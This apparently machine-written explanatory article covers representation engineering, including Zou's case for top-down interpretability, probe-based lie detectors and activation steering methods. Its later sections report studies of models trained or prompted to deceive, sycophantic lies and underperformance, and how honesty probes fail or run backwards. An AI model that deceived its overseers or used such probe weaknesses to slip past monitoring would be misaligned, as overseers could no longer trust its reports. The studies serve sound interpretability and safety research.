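# Andy Zou's case for top-down interpretability, and research on steering language models through their activations

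## Zou's argument for studying representations instead of circuits

Top-down interpretability is an approach to understanding neural networks, the programs behind AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. A network learns its computations through training instead of having them written by developers. These computations consist of billions of learned numbers, and reading them one by one explains very little. Top-down researchers instead look for patterns across many of a network's internal numbers that are associated with concepts such as honesty or harm. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named this approach and defended it at length in *Representation Engineering*. They contrast it with what they call the bottom-up approach of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by finding its parts and how they interact.

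Andy Zou, the paper's lead author, is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and a cofounder and chief technology officer of Gray Swan AI, according to his undated AI Frontiers author page, *Andy Zou*. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company stress-tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026), which Zou co-wrote, lists him at Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation.

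### Activations, directions and circuits

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and these numbers are its activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer one list per token runs through the whole model. Researchers call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write it as a running sum:

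h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ. The attention term is what the layer brings in from other tokens, and the MLP term is what it then computes for each token separately. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original input plus everything the layers so far have added.

A list of numbers is also a point in a space, and a direction in that space is another list of the same length. Zou's work depends on the idea that some directions correspond to concepts. A researcher can score how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the stream and the concept's direction entry by entry and summing the products. She can also add a multiple of the direction to the stream while the model runs, which changes the numbers the later layers work from. For example, if the stream held only three numbers, (2, −1, 4), and the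 direction for honesty were (0.6, 0, 0.8), the honesty score would be 1.2 + 0 + 3.2 = 4.4. Adding twice the direction would change the stream to (3.2, −1, 5.6) and raise the score to 6.4. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which use thousands of numbers.

A circuit describes how parts of a network together produce some behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or features (their word for structures in the activations that correspond to a concept) and whose edges are the flow of information between them. One well-known example consists of two attention heads, units within the attention step, that together help a model pick up patterns from its prompt. A researcher with an honesty direction can measure how strongly the pattern is present but may not know which parts of the network produced it, whereas a circuit shows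 which parts passed what information to which others.

### The case from brains, gases and assembly code

Zou and colleagues take their central contrast from cognitive neuroscience, where the Sherringtonian view explains thinking through neurons and the connections between them, while the Hopfieldian view explains it through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They argue that the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms well but has had less success explaining complex phenomena, and that the Hopfieldian view is more promising for higher cognition. They class mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian and propose to supply the missing Hopfieldian counterpart.

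The parallel with neuroscience is suggestive, but the troubles of the Sherringtonian view in brains may not carry over to models. Neuroscientists study population activity partly because they can record only a small share of a brain's neurons and seldom know how they all connect. A researcher who has a model's weights can read every activation and connection, and can rerun the same input as often as she likes. Zou and colleagues also exaggerate a little when they write that the Hopfieldian view had no analogue in machine learning, since their own review of earlier work lists several papers from 2017 and 2018 on directions that represent concepts.

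They also make a more general argument from emergence. They cite "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, to argue that complex phenomena need to be studied from the top down as well as from the bottom up, in units that suit the phenomena. They define an emergent phenomenon as one that does not exist in a system's parts, so a list of the parts can miss it. They think this matters for controlling a system as well as understanding it, because changing a low-level mechanism often has diffuse and unexpected effects at higher levels. They also note that safety engineers commonly work from the top down.

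In an appendix, Zou and his coauthors argue from usefulness. One could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a computer program from its assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor executes, but that doesn't mean anyone should. They argue that representations likewise deserve study at their own level. I would not rely heavily on the assembly comparison.

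A programmer can ignore assembly code because a compiler produced it from the source code by fixed rules, but nobody has such rules for translating between a network's neurons and a label such as "honesty". Zou and colleagues also describe mechanistic interpretability as a search for a network's "source code", so researchers in that field want a higher-level description too.

In his talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) added an example from physics. The particles in a gas move chaotically, yet one equation, the ideal gas law PV = nRT, relates the gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T (n is the amount of gas and R a constant). Newton's laws govern the particles, but we can predict how the gas as a whole will behave without them. Zou described the ideal gas law as "protected by statistical mechanics". He compared it to Zipf's law in language, under which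 a word's rank in a frequency list is enough to predict how often it occurs. He hopes to find rules of this kind for neural networks.

Zou also complained that while rules that hold in small models and constrained settings are interesting, they were having little impact on how people monitor and control the systems in use. He was applying to interpretability a point that researchers who study attacks on AI like to make, that attacks on systems nobody uses don't matter much. This complaint doesn't depend on his analogies. It could be true even if circuits were the right thing to study and the work was merely slow.

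### Could circuits explain a network even in principle?

Zou and colleagues write in their appendix that both representations and circuits deserve research, and few circuit researchers would object. They make a stronger claim in their review of earlier work, that circuits are unlikely to explain neural networks fully, "even in principle". This is in tension with the appendix, where they grant that representations derive from nonlinear interactions among neurons. If so, a complete account at the level of neurons exists, even if it is unreadable.

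The strong claim depends on what counts as a circuit. If any subgraph of the computation counts, as in the definition that Barez and colleagues use, then the whole graph is a circuit that reproduces the network exactly. The claim is interesting only if a circuit has to be small enough for a person to follow. But then it is a claim about size, and an argument from principle probably can't settle it.

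As evidence, Zou and colleagues cite findings that networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. Veit and colleagues found this in 2016 in ResNets, a family of networks whose layers also add to a running sum, and two papers from 2023 found similar properties in language models. Zou and colleagues connect this with iterative refinement, the idea that each layer slightly improves an existing representation. They conclude that such findings are incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

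The running sum helps explain the result. If you delete layer 20 from a 40-layer model, layer 21 still receives the original input and everything layers 1 to 19 added, and only layer 20's contribution is missing. The later layers will compute somewhat different things from the altered stream, but most of the information they use is still there.

This rules out a network in which each step of a computation happens in only one place and a single cut stops everything, but it leaves open a circuit with backups. Such a circuit can still be diagrammed, just as an engineer can diagram an airliner's duplicate hydraulic lines. One of the two 2023 papers has "self-repair" in its title, and if a later component makes up for the loss of an earlier one, that is an interaction between parts, which is what a circuit diagram records. A network can also lose a particular skill while keeping its overall performance,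 so its average performance after losing a layer is weak evidence about whether a specific behaviour depended on that layer.

Redundancy makes circuits harder to find. If a researcher disables a component and a backup takes over, the output barely changes, and she may wrongly conclude that the component did nothing. Barez and colleagues accept that transformers can process the same information in many places, depending on the input, and that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. They call the limits of mechanistic analysis open challenges and "not fundamental barriers", though they don't show that redundancy will stay limited enough for researchers to map. Layer removal therefore supports only the weaker claim that small, tidy circuits will often be incomplete. Directions can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a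 model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

### What would protect an honesty direction?

Statistical mechanics explains why people can use the gas law without tracking individual molecules. It derives the law by averaging over an enormous number of particles, and it gives the size of the expected error. Relative fluctuations shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of particles, so for a mole of gas they come to about one part in a trillion. It also predicts that the law fails at high pressure or low temperature, when the size of the molecules and the attraction between them begin to matter.

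Nobody has a comparable theory for an honesty direction. The nearest candidate is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that directions in a model's activation space can represent concepts. Researchers could then measure a concept by projecting activations onto its direction, and change it by adding that direction to the activations. Barez and colleagues list the hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses, none of which has been rigorously proven, and its weaker version covers only some concepts. Even if it were proven, researchers would still have to establish whether a given direction tracks honesty or something else, such as a confident tone, and on which inputs the measurement is wrong.

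Zou could answer that the gas law came before its theory. Robert Boyle published the relation between pressure and volume in 1662, and it was useful for some two centuries before Maxwell and Boltzmann developed statistical mechanics. That seems right, but it means that researchers have to test an honesty direction widely before they can trust it, as they did with Boyle's law. Zou made a similar argument when a listener asked how robust his measurements of truth could be. He replied that his method needs perhaps 128 examples in a narrow format, and that the control it gives carries over quite well to other settings and styles of prompt.

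In the same answer he observed that a measurement stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A model that developers train to score well on an honesty direction may learn to do so without becoming more honest, whereas molecules don't behave differently because an engineer relies on the gas law. A lie detector also has to be right about a single answer, while the gas law predicts the pressure in a container and not the path of a molecule. Zipf's law similarly predicts how common a word is, not which word comes next.

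Statistical mechanics explains the behavior of a gas through the behavior of its molecules. To explain honesty in the same way, an obvious place to start would be circuit research, which could identify the parts of the network that write the honesty direction into the residual stream and the later parts that read it.

### The 2025 version of the argument, and the replies

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) took the argument further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks is the last-named author of the 2023 paper, but Zou did not co-write the essay. Much of it restates the case from complex systems. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do not count every neuron's contribution to a decision. The essay also cites again the fact that models largely keep their behaviour when entire layers are removed, this time as "a strong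 argument" for the top-down approach.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a new argument, based on length. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long, less than a kilobyte. If a text that short captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave out the long tail of unusual cases, where risks often arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results from mechanistic research, and conclude that the field should scale such work down and plan on the assumption that it will fail. The 2023 appendix had called for research at both levels.

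The argument works well against attempts to explain an entire model in a paragraph, but circuit researchers rarely promise that. They usually pick a single behaviour and look for the parts that suffice to reproduce it on a set of test inputs, and an account of one behaviour can be much shorter than the model. The argument also applies to directions. A single vector of a few thousand numbers is a drastic compression of whatever a model does when it lies, and there is no obvious reason it should preserve the unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott might reply that a direction is a tool for control and doesn't have to explain anything, but the unusual cases it misses would be just as dangerous.

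A few months later, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, addressed the complexity argument in general terms, without naming Zou or Hendrycks. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists have not given up. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to abandon the field, but a weaker answer to Zou, because determinism does not make explanations short and biologists themselves often work at the level of organs or populations. Potts conceded that he could not yet point to a success story in AI safety, which comes close to Zou's practical complaint.

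A forum post, *SAE vs. RepE*, replied to the essay. Its author saw no reason why both approaches couldn't be useful, and pointed to encouraging experiments with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One reader was less enthusiastic about an experiment in which researchers replaced "Texas" with "China" inside a model's computation. The researchers had multiplied the Texas features by minus two, and the reader argued that multiplying by zero should have been enough if the method had separated the concepts cleanly.

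Perhaps the best reply to Zou is that mechanistic researchers study directions too. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds are directions, and features can be the nodes of a circuit. Zou and colleagues described circuits in 2023 as connections between "neurons or features". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines the field by its search for causal mechanisms and doesn't require these to consist of neurons. Barez and colleagues count methods that look for concepts in activations as mechanistic once researchers combine them with interventions, such as steering along a concept's direction, a standard that Zou's work has met since 2023.

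He would have some grounds to resist the label. Barez and colleagues also warn that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but does not explain the mechanism, since an added vector may affect several features at once or work by an unintended route. Steering with a direction is still a different task from tracing how the network computes it. Researchers disagree about whether making a model safe requires that tracing. Hendrycks and Hiscott think safety work can make significant progress without it. Barez and colleagues think some tasks require it, including finding out why a model deceives, verifying that a model lacks a capability, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs.

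## Reading experiments: what a linear direction shows about a model

Zou's group ran experiments to test whether a given direction measures honesty, because analogies with gases and brains can't establish that. In the simplest experiments, they read a model's activations without changing them, using a method they call linear artificial tomography (LAT) and compare to brain imaging.

### How the method finds a direction

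A researcher begins by writing prompts that vary the concept. To study truthfulness, she shows the model a question with an answer, asks it to consider the amount of truthfulness in the text, and ends the prompt with "The amount of truthfulness is". To study a behaviour such as honesty, she puts each statement after two different instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. The wording affects how accurately the concept can be read. When Zou and colleagues tried to read how pleasant a situation is, accuracy fell sharply if they showed the model only the situations without asking about pleasantness.

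She then records the activations. For a concept, she normally records them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model states the amount. For a behaviour, she records them at every token of the reply, because the model has to be honest or dishonest throughout.

In the third step she pairs up the recordings, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction, called the first principal component, is the reading vector v. She scores a new text x by taking the dot product h(x) · v of its activations h(x) with v, which is the same multiplying and summing as before.

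PCA starts by subtracting the average vector, which can remove the honesty signal if every difference is honest minus dishonest. Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1), where the first number reflects honesty and the second reflects the topic. Their average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves only the topic. Zou and colleagues avoid this for behaviours by reversing the sign of every second difference. The list becomes (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1), which averages to zero and varies most in the first number.

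PCA needs no labels, and as few as five examples can be enough. But it doesn't determine which end of v is the honest end or which layer is best to read, so Zou and colleagues used a few labelled examples to choose both. The pairs also have to differ mainly in the intended concept. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of their runs on question-answering benchmarks may score far below the reported average because the random sample of examples happens to contain some superficial feature, which the first component captures instead.

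### What the readings found

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its MC1 version, the model chooses among several answers, only one of which is correct. Standard scoring counts the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Zou and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat models. In one, they asked each model to rate the truthfulness of every answer on a seven-step verbal scale. In the other, they scored the answers with a reading vector for truthfulness.

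| Model size (parameters) | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | Reading vector, from three sets of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

For the largest model, asking for a rating accounts for most of the improvement, and reading adds at most 10.6 points. For the smallest model, asking barely helps, while reading nearly doubles the score. Reading therefore seems most useful when a model's activations contain information that doesn't yet show up in its ratings. The three sets of examples came from different sources, and one had only five training examples, which a LLaMA model had generated. Their similar results make it less likely that the vector just fits the quirks of one dataset.

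To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues gave the model true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest. The resulting direction identified the instruction in over 90% of new examples. This is limited evidence that the direction represents honesty, since one that only tracked which instruction the model received would do just as well.

Zou and colleagues therefore also tried scenes in which the prompt gives the model a reason to lie. Their lie detector adds up the negated honesty scores from 20 middle layers at each token. In one scene, the model plays a student who earned a D−, threw out the teacher's gradebook and has to report the grade. The detector responded more strongly when the model claimed a B+ than when it admitted the D−. But it also responded to the words "say that I did better" in the honest answer, where the model explained why it shouldn't lie. A similar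 indicator for immorality responded to a harmless use of "use the gun", and the researchers acknowledge that it may not reliably track intent. They present these scenes as illustrations and leave a full evaluation to later work.

### Is a wrong answer a lie?

Zou and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from the TruthfulQA results. They attribute the low standard scores largely to the model "knowingly" departing from its own concept of truth, which they call dishonesty. They also suggest that larger models may be less honest, because the models' ratings improve with size but their standard scores don't.

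I don't think the experiment establishes this. Standard scoring measures how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, and a popular misconception is probable because people often write it. The reading comes from a different prompt, which asks about truthfulness. So the experiment shows that the model can often tell a true answer from a false one when asked to consider truthfulness, but not that it does so while answering. Similarly, someone who repeats that people use only ten percent of their brains may well reject the claim if you ask her whether it is true, but that means she was careless, not that she lied. To show that a model lies, researchers would at least have to find the truth in its activations while it produces the false answer.

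The blogger Scott Alexander went further in *The Road To Honest AI*, a popular account of the research. He wrote that models are lying when they "hallucinate", for instance by inventing legal cases, because the honesty pattern weakens whenever they do it. Zou and colleagues observed their detector responding to hallucinations, but a direction that tracks uncertainty could produce the same result.

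### Four tests, and one experiment that applied three

Zou and colleagues are more careful when they set out what counts as evidence. They list four kinds of test:

- Correlation: does the direction predict the concept, including on unfamiliar data?
- Manipulation: does strengthening or suppressing the direction change the model's behaviour?
- Termination: does performance drop when researchers remove the direction, which would show that the model needs it?
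- Recovery: if researchers remove the concept completely and put back only this direction, does performance return?

Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. In the earlier example, the stream (2, −1, 4) had a score of 4.4 on the honesty direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 4.4 times the direction leaves (−0.64, −1, 0.48), which has a score of zero.

They apply this scheme most clearly in an experiment on utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the person in it. They gave LLaMA-2-Chat 13B pairs of scenarios and extracted directions in several ways, including PCA, logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe) and the difference between the average activations for better and worse scenarios. To test correlation, they classified new pairs. To test manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios midway, had the model continue each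 one with the direction added or subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether adding it gave the more positive text. To test termination, they removed the direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

The direction from logistic regression classified best, but steering with it barely changed the model's behaviour. Another direction, the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", classified and steered well, yet removing it hardly reduced accuracy. The PCA direction had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference of averages did best overall.

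This is good evidence that a direction can predict a concept without the model relying on it. It supports LAT less strongly, because the method that performed best uses labels, which the researchers usually avoid. They also report no recovery test here, and positive sentiment is only a rough stand-in for utility.

### Greenblatt's objection and the replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Alexander in *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*. Alexander had contrasted the method with a search for single "honesty" neurons, but Greenblatt thought the natural comparison was with linear probes, already a very well-known technique. As far as he could tell, Zou and colleagues compared the two only in the utility experiment, where the probe read the concept just as well. He expected ordinary probes to do about as well elsewhere, though they might need more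 data. He was also unimpressed that the method needs no labels, since someone still has to build a dataset that varies mainly in the right concept, which is similar in practice to labelling it.

He also questioned what the honesty direction represents. It may indicate that the text contains a lie rather than that the model is about to tell one. Adding the direction could then make a model lie as a prompt full of lies does, by giving it a pattern to continue. The gradebook scene fits this reading, since the detector reacted to talk of lying in an honest answer. The difference matters for stopping a lie before the model tells it.

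Greenblatt granted that LAT differs from ordinary probes in that the direction it finds also controls the model, as Dan Hendrycks had pointed out in reply to a similar objection. Zou also made this point in a forum comment and added that ordinary probes often generalise poorly. He credited LAT's success to the careful choice of task and token. The researcher he was answering replied that for monitoring, correlation matters most, and that LAT did worse than an ordinary probe on familiar data. The researcher added that even if causal influence did help, the difference of averages would still be better than LAT, and that this method is just an ordinary probe with a heavy penalty on large weights.

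Hendrycks's reply shows that LAT can do something most probes can't. But someone who only wants a lie detector needs evidence that LAT detects lies better, and Greenblatt guessed that the link with control would improve detection moderately at most.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They had models answer factual questions while playing characters such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

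On Llama 3.3 70B, Zou's direction scored 0.921, but in that test a probe could identify the false answers from the system prompt alone. When the researchers put true and false answers after the same character prompt, the direction scored 0.824. A logistic-regression probe with nearly the same training examples fell from 0.862 to 0.438, which supports Zou's claim about generalisation. But ordinary probes with other training data reached 0.885 and 0.901 in the harder test, and a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues reached 0.976. The choice of training examples seems to matter more than the choice between PCA and logistic regression.

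### What else a probe can pick up

Researchers worried about probes well before anyone used them to detect lies. Belinkov reviewed the main problems in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). One is that a high score may reflect what the probe has memorised rather than what the model represents. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the probe again on random labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones. Linear probes usually pass this check.

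A probe can find information the model never uses. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property didn't help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it. Belinkov calls the gap between the probe and the original model a main limitation of probing. Zou tries to close that gap with manipulation and termination tests.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 tests that found problems with lie detection. In "Still no lie detector for language models", Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes misclassified negated versions of statements from their own training data. A probe that had learned truth should classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" correctly. Levy tested classifiers based on Zou's work, which caught lies but raised many false alarms. They seemed to separate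 recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

Probes can also detect obedience instead of honesty. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". Zou's direction scored 0.069, so it nearly always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more honest. Most of the other published probes did about as badly. Zou's training examples suggest a reason. All the statements in them are true, so they obey an instruction to be honest and disobey an instruction to be untruthful. Honesty and obedience therefore coincide in every example. The new probe avoids this problem because its training data include cases where the true answer breaks the instruction.

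Wording can also confound these experiments. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The reply "I do not know the answer." is a lie if the model knows the answer and an honest admission otherwise. The researchers built directions by having models play deceptive and honest characters, and found that these directions mostly tracked the wording of a reply. When lies and honest denials used identical words, the main directions did no better than random ones could on two of four models, and only about as well as the best random ones on a third.

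Al Zami and colleagues then compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, and put the same scripted denial after each. The resulting "knowledge" direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. This direction is closer to what lie detection requires, because it measures whether the model knows the answer.

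### Why a truth probe can run backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) suggests that a truth probe can score far below 0.5 on a deceptive model for a simpler reason than the model hiding the truth or no longer representing it. In a small game, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and flip when reporting to a rival.

| Who asks | True answer | Prescribed answer | Score from a probe that tracks the prescribed answer |
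|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | low |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | high |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | high |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | low |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on the ally rows only. The true answer and the prescribed answer are identical there, so either label produces the same probe, and she can't tell from the training data which of the two it measures. In the rival rows, the two answers are opposites. If the probe tracks the prescribed answer, it gives high scores exactly where the true answer is 0, so its AUROC for truth on those rows is 0. For any probe in this game, the AUROC for truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer on the rival rows add up to 1.

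Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely in the evaluation. A probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true answer could still be decoded from them. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so separating the true answer from the model's answer in the training data may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also states the true bit, so the probe may be decoding a stored copy of it.

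Ally-trained probes don't always give reversed readings on rival trials. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, they scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those trials. In a further experiment, two probes were both perfect on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Good results in truthful settings therefore can't show how well a probe will work when the model deceives. Zou's truthfulness vectors may share this ambiguity, since they came from ordinary question-answering examples with no deceptive context.

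### Does broader training fix the problem?

Natarajan and colleagues looked for a single probe that would work across ten deception datasets. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe raised the average AUROC by 0.032, from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, which inflates the gain. When they specified the type of deception in advance and tested on synthetic examples, the matching probe beat the baseline for 12 of 16 types, which helps a developer who knows which kind of lie to look for.

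A model's activations may well contain the information that a general probe would need. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on reports about insider trading, where it scored 0.706. When they restricted the same training data to a small set of directions, chosen with the help of labelled insider-trading examples, the score rose to about 0.93. The original probe had relied on the wrong directions. They also tried selecting directions without those labels, by having a language model judge which ones looked general. This recovered much of the gain on insider trading, but only a quarter of the gain when the task was spotting deliberate underperformance.

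In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) similarly found that their probes transferred well between five types of truth, including facts, logic and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Training on all the types together fixed this, so a direction that covers them all exists. But the fix required examples of sycophantic lies, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new kinds of deception.

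They also used the directions to steer a model. Most of the directions specific to one type of truth made it slightly more confident in correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction made it slightly less confident. The test was purely factual, which may have put the general direction at a disadvantage. Still, the result complicates Hendrycks's reply to the critics, because the direction that detected lies most broadly was not good for controlling the model.

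## Steering experiments: Turner's activation addition and Zou's control methods

A direction can predict honesty without affecting what a model does, so Zou's group also added directions to models' activations to see whether the models' behaviour changed. A group led by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had published a simple way of doing this five months earlier.

### How activation addition works

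Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, call their method activation addition, or ActAdd. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in the property she wants more of, such as "Love" and "Hate". She runs the model on each, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the second recording from the first to get a steering vector. She then runs the model on a new prompt, adds the steering vector times a coefficient c at the same layer, and lets the remaining layers carry on as usual:

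h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Suppose the stream holds only two numbers, (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate". The steering vector is (2, −1). With c = 2 she adds (4, −2), so an activation of (0, 4) in the new prompt becomes (4, 2).

Real prompts have several tokens, so the method pads the shorter prompt to the length of the longer one and produces one vector for each position. Turner and colleagues add these vectors to the activations at the start of the new prompt, and the change affects later tokens through attention.

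When the group added the activations for "Love" alone, with a large coefficient, the text was rather unloving, probably because those activations also contain a lot that is common to any prompt. Subtracting a second prompt's activations removes this common part. With the subtraction, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". That was the best of three attempts, and some vectors failed. The group tried for about an hour to find a vector that made the model speak French, without success, but a reader later found one using sentences that switch from English to French partway through.

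### What it changed, and at what cost

The wedding experiment is the clearest success. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, with a vector equal to its activations for "weddings" minus those for a blank space. When they steered at the best layer, over 90% of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

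A model that only repeated the word "wedding" would pass that test, so they also measured how well the steered model predicted ordinary web text. It predicted sentences about weddings better than before and other sentences about as well. It also answered general-knowledge questions about as well as before. But weddings were an unusually good topic. When the group tried other topics and had GPT-3.5 judge the results, the share of relevant continuations rose by only 5–20%, and "art" did not show even that increase.

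A 2024 revision of the paper added toxicity tests. The researchers gave models 1,000 text openings that tend to bring out offensive continuations, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. On OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, steering lowered average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112. But disfluency, which measures how improbable the text is according to another language model, rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On the newer LLaMA-3, both changes were small, with toxicity falling from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rising from 6.3 to 6.7.

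Turner and colleagues also report that steering OPT worked better than prompting it for non-toxic text, which raised toxicity to 0.200. This is weak evidence about chat models, because OPT was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

Turner and colleagues had a larger aim than changing the topic or tone. They suspect that models have abilities that no prompt brings out. For example, a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and mathematicians who write awkwardly may have the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, but it will assign eloquent mathematics a low probability because its training data contained none. Steering might activate both abilities at once. The experiments on weddings, sentiment and toxicity don't test this idea, and they acknowledge that they haven't examined steering's effect on reasoning. They also doubt that steering can teach a model a new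 skill.

### Zou's three controllers

Zou and colleagues compared several controllers, their term for whatever is used to steer a model. The simplest is the reading vector from their reading experiments. It is fixed in advance, so it pushes the activations in the same direction whatever the input, which they suspected would limit it.

Their second controller, the contrast vector, depends on the input. To make a model more truthful about a question, they run the question once with "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", subtract the activations, and add a multiple of the difference while the model processes the plain question. They do this at several layers. Because a change at one layer alters the activations at later layers, they start with the earliest and apply each change before computing the contrast for the next layer. This takes more than three times the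 usual computation for every answer.

The third controller, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), avoids that cost by training the change into the weights. It leaves the model's original weight matrices alone and adds a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 has 25 million entries, while a 5,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 5,000 matrix have only 80,000 between them, and Zou and colleagues used this width of 8. They train the corrections on ordinary instructions and answers, so that the activations of the adapted model move towards a shifted target:

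target = h(x) + α[h(x₊) − h(x₋)] + βv

loss = ‖h_adapted(x) − target‖

Here h(x) is the original model's activation for the plain input, x₊ and x₋ are the same input with the two contrasting instructions, and v is an optional reading vector. The loss is the distance between the adapted model's activations and the target, summed over the chosen layers and excluding the tokens before the answer.

For honesty, they set α = 5 and β = 0. If the original activation is (0, 4) and the contrast is (2, −1), the target is (10, −1). An adapted model that produces (7, 3) is off by (−3, 4), a loss of 5. Training took 40 to 80 steps with 16 examples each. The corrections can then be merged into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed.

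Zou and colleagues also distinguish three operations that a researcher can perform with a vector v:

| Operation | Formula | Result for h = (0, 4), v = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add | h′ = h + v | (2, 3) |
| Conditional add | h′ = h + sign(h · v)v | (−2, 5) |
| Project out | h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²)v | (1.6, 3.2) |

The conditional version pushes an activation further in whichever direction along v it already points. In the example, h · v is −4, so the operation subtracts v. Developers can use it to strengthen a signal only where it is present, for example to make a model react more strongly to a harmful request without making it treat harmless ones as harmful. Projecting out is the removal step used in the termination tests.

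### The TruthfulQA comparison

Zou's group tested these controllers on TruthfulQA's misconception questions, with the standard scoring. They report that simply prompting the model to be truthful did not help. Steering did:

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| ActAdd (Zou's variant) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
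| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The contrast vector brought the 13B model to about the accuracy that Zou's group got by reading truthfulness from its activations. This result is better evidence than reading alone because it shows the vector influences which answer the model selects. Zou's group used a separate set of ordinary instructions to extract the reading vector and train LoRRA, so the gains from those two methods don't come from fitting the test questions. They compute the contrast vector from each test question, but this doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

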